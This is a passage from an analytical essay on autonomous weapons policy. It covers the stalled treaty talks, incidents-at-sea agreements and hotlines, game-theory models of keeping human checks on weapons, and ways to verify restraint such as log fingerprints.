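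The convention's review conference in November was supposed to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

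Løvold describes how the text changed on the last night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, it proposed to "elaborate" an instrument and no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions. The experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft a text, and only then will states decide whether it binds them.

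Switzerland's ambassador, who chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Two more years of work on the draft could make a later treaty quicker to conclude, but the same governments will still be able to veto it.

Even a strong treaty might leave much of the problem uncovered. The expert group's draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A system like Maven, in which a person approves each strike, would probably fall outside that definition even if the person had only 86 seconds to do so. Løvold thinks states that want rules should now seek them outside the convention. States did this for landmines in 1997, and most of the world joined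 the resulting treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

### Incidents agreements and hotlines

Rival armed forces can reduce the risk of an accidental clash without agreeing on which weapons to allow. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement after years of collisions and near misses. It required ships to keep clear of one another, to signal their intentions and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side. Officers from the two navies met every year to review what had gone wrong.

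Naval officers on both sides thought it worked, though improving relations between the two countries in the early 1970s may also have helped. It did not stop deliberate provocation. In February 1988, Soviet warships bumped two American ships in the Black Sea to contest their right to be there.

Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. States would agree on how uncrewed craft should behave near foreign forces, mark the craft so that others can recognise them, and declare some areas off limits. A captain who knows that a drone will hold its course when his ship turns is less likely to mistake its behaviour for an attack.

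Such an agreement can also add time by keeping vessels apart. If uncrewed boats have to stay five kilometres from foreign warships, a boat that suddenly turns towards one at 74 kilometres an hour takes about four minutes to reach it. The warship's crew could radio the boat's owner, fire a warning shot and still have time to defend themselves. A missile flying at 300 metres per second would cover the same distance in less than 17 seconds.

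A hotline helps only if someone answers it. In February 2023, shortly after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. India and Pakistan had a military hotline in 2022, but India still took two days to explain the stray BrahMos missile publicly. A duty officer who can confirm a malfunction without waiting for a minister would be more useful than better equipment. Governments are reluctant to give a junior officer that power because an early admission may turn out to be wrong.

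### Does the slower side lose?

The strongest objection to all these measures is that an armed force that slows down will lose to one that does not. American officials often talk this way. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat", as Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. That remark is about bureaucracy, though, and buying weapons faster is easily confused with firing them faster. A military can buy a weapon sooner without reducing the checks made before it fires.

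Blue and Red, the two navies from the drone example, can show when the objection holds. Each decides whether to keep a human check on its weapons or drop it. If only one side drops the check, it gains 6 from speed and loses 2 from accidents, for a net gain of 4, while the side that keeps it loses 10. If both drop it, neither is faster than the other, and their systems cause more accidents by reacting to each other, so each loses 5. In each cell, Blue's result comes first.

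| | Red keeps the check | Red drops the check |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue keeps the check** | 0, 0 | −10, 4 |
| **Blue drops the check** | 4, −10 | −5, −5 |

Whatever Red does, Blue does better by dropping the check. Red reasons the same way, so both drop it and get −5 each, when they could have kept it and got 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and if it describes the world correctly, telling Blue to keep the check unilaterally is bad advice.

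The numbers can plausibly be different. If accidents cost 7 when one side drops the check and 9 when both do, the game changes.

| | Red keeps the check | Red drops the check |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue keeps the check** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **Blue drops the check** | −1, −10 | −9, −9 |

Blue now prefers to keep the check as long as Red does, and would drop it only out of fear that Red will. If *p* is the chance that Red drops it, Blue expects −10*p* from keeping the check and −1 − 8*p* from dropping it, so keeping it is better when *p* is below one half. Mutual restraint is therefore stable if each side is reasonably confident that the other will keep the check, but a rumour could end it by raising either side's estimate of *p* above one half.

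Where speed gains little, keeping a check is better whatever the other side does. An armed force that renews its old target data, tests updates on a few units first and deletes unused code gives its enemy almost no advantage. Much of the argument about a race for speed concerns the last seconds of missile defence, so it is a poor reason to skip these steps.

Nobody can measure these payoffs, and the two sides may disagree about them. A government that thinks its software is nearly perfect will believe it is in the first game even if accidents put it in the second. Publishing accident investigations could help by giving both sides a more realistic idea of the harm accidents cause.

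### What verification would have to do

Restraint can survive even in the prisoner's dilemma if the two sides expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose they choose again every month, and if one discovers that the other has cheated, both drop their checks for good. A cheat gains 4 a month until discovery and loses 5 a month afterwards. Let *w* be the weight that a government gives to next month compared with this one, and *T* the number of months before discovery. Cheating does not pay if:

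**4(1 − *w*ᵀ) ≤ 5*w*ᵀ, or *w*ᵀ ≥ 4/9**

If *w* is 0.9, the agreement holds as long as the other side discovers cheating within seven months. In a crisis, when a government thinks the next month may not matter because a war could begin first, *w* might fall to 0.5. The other side would then have to discover the cheating within one month. Inspections that are adequate in peacetime may therefore be too slow in a crisis, when they matter most. The rule of permanent punishment is also dangerous if inspectors can be wrong, which is a reason for the two sides to discuss a suspected violation before responding.

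Restraints built into software are hard to verify. Satellites can count missile silos but cannot detect whether a person has to approve a launch, and an engineer may be able to remove that step in minutes. Governments will not hand over the code, since an enemy could search it for weaknesses. Restraints that are visible and slow to reverse are easier to trust. For example, inspectors can see how many launchers a drone ship carries, whether it has left port and how close it comes to other vessels, and adding launchers takes weeks in a shipyard.

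One side can sometimes start slowing down without an agreement. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American nuclear bombers off alert, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar steps eight days later. Bombers parked without weapons are fairly easy to observe. The Cold War was also nearly over, so both leaders had much less to fear from slowing down alone.

For software, verification may have to focus on establishing what happened once an incident has occurred. Each side could regularly give the other a cryptographic fingerprint of its weapons' logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters the logs but does not reveal their contents. If a drone then fired on a ship, the drone's owner could release the log, and the other side could confirm that nobody had changed it since the fingerprint was shared. The fingerprint would not prove that the log had recorded everything,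 so the two sides would still need radar tracks or wreckage to compare the log with.
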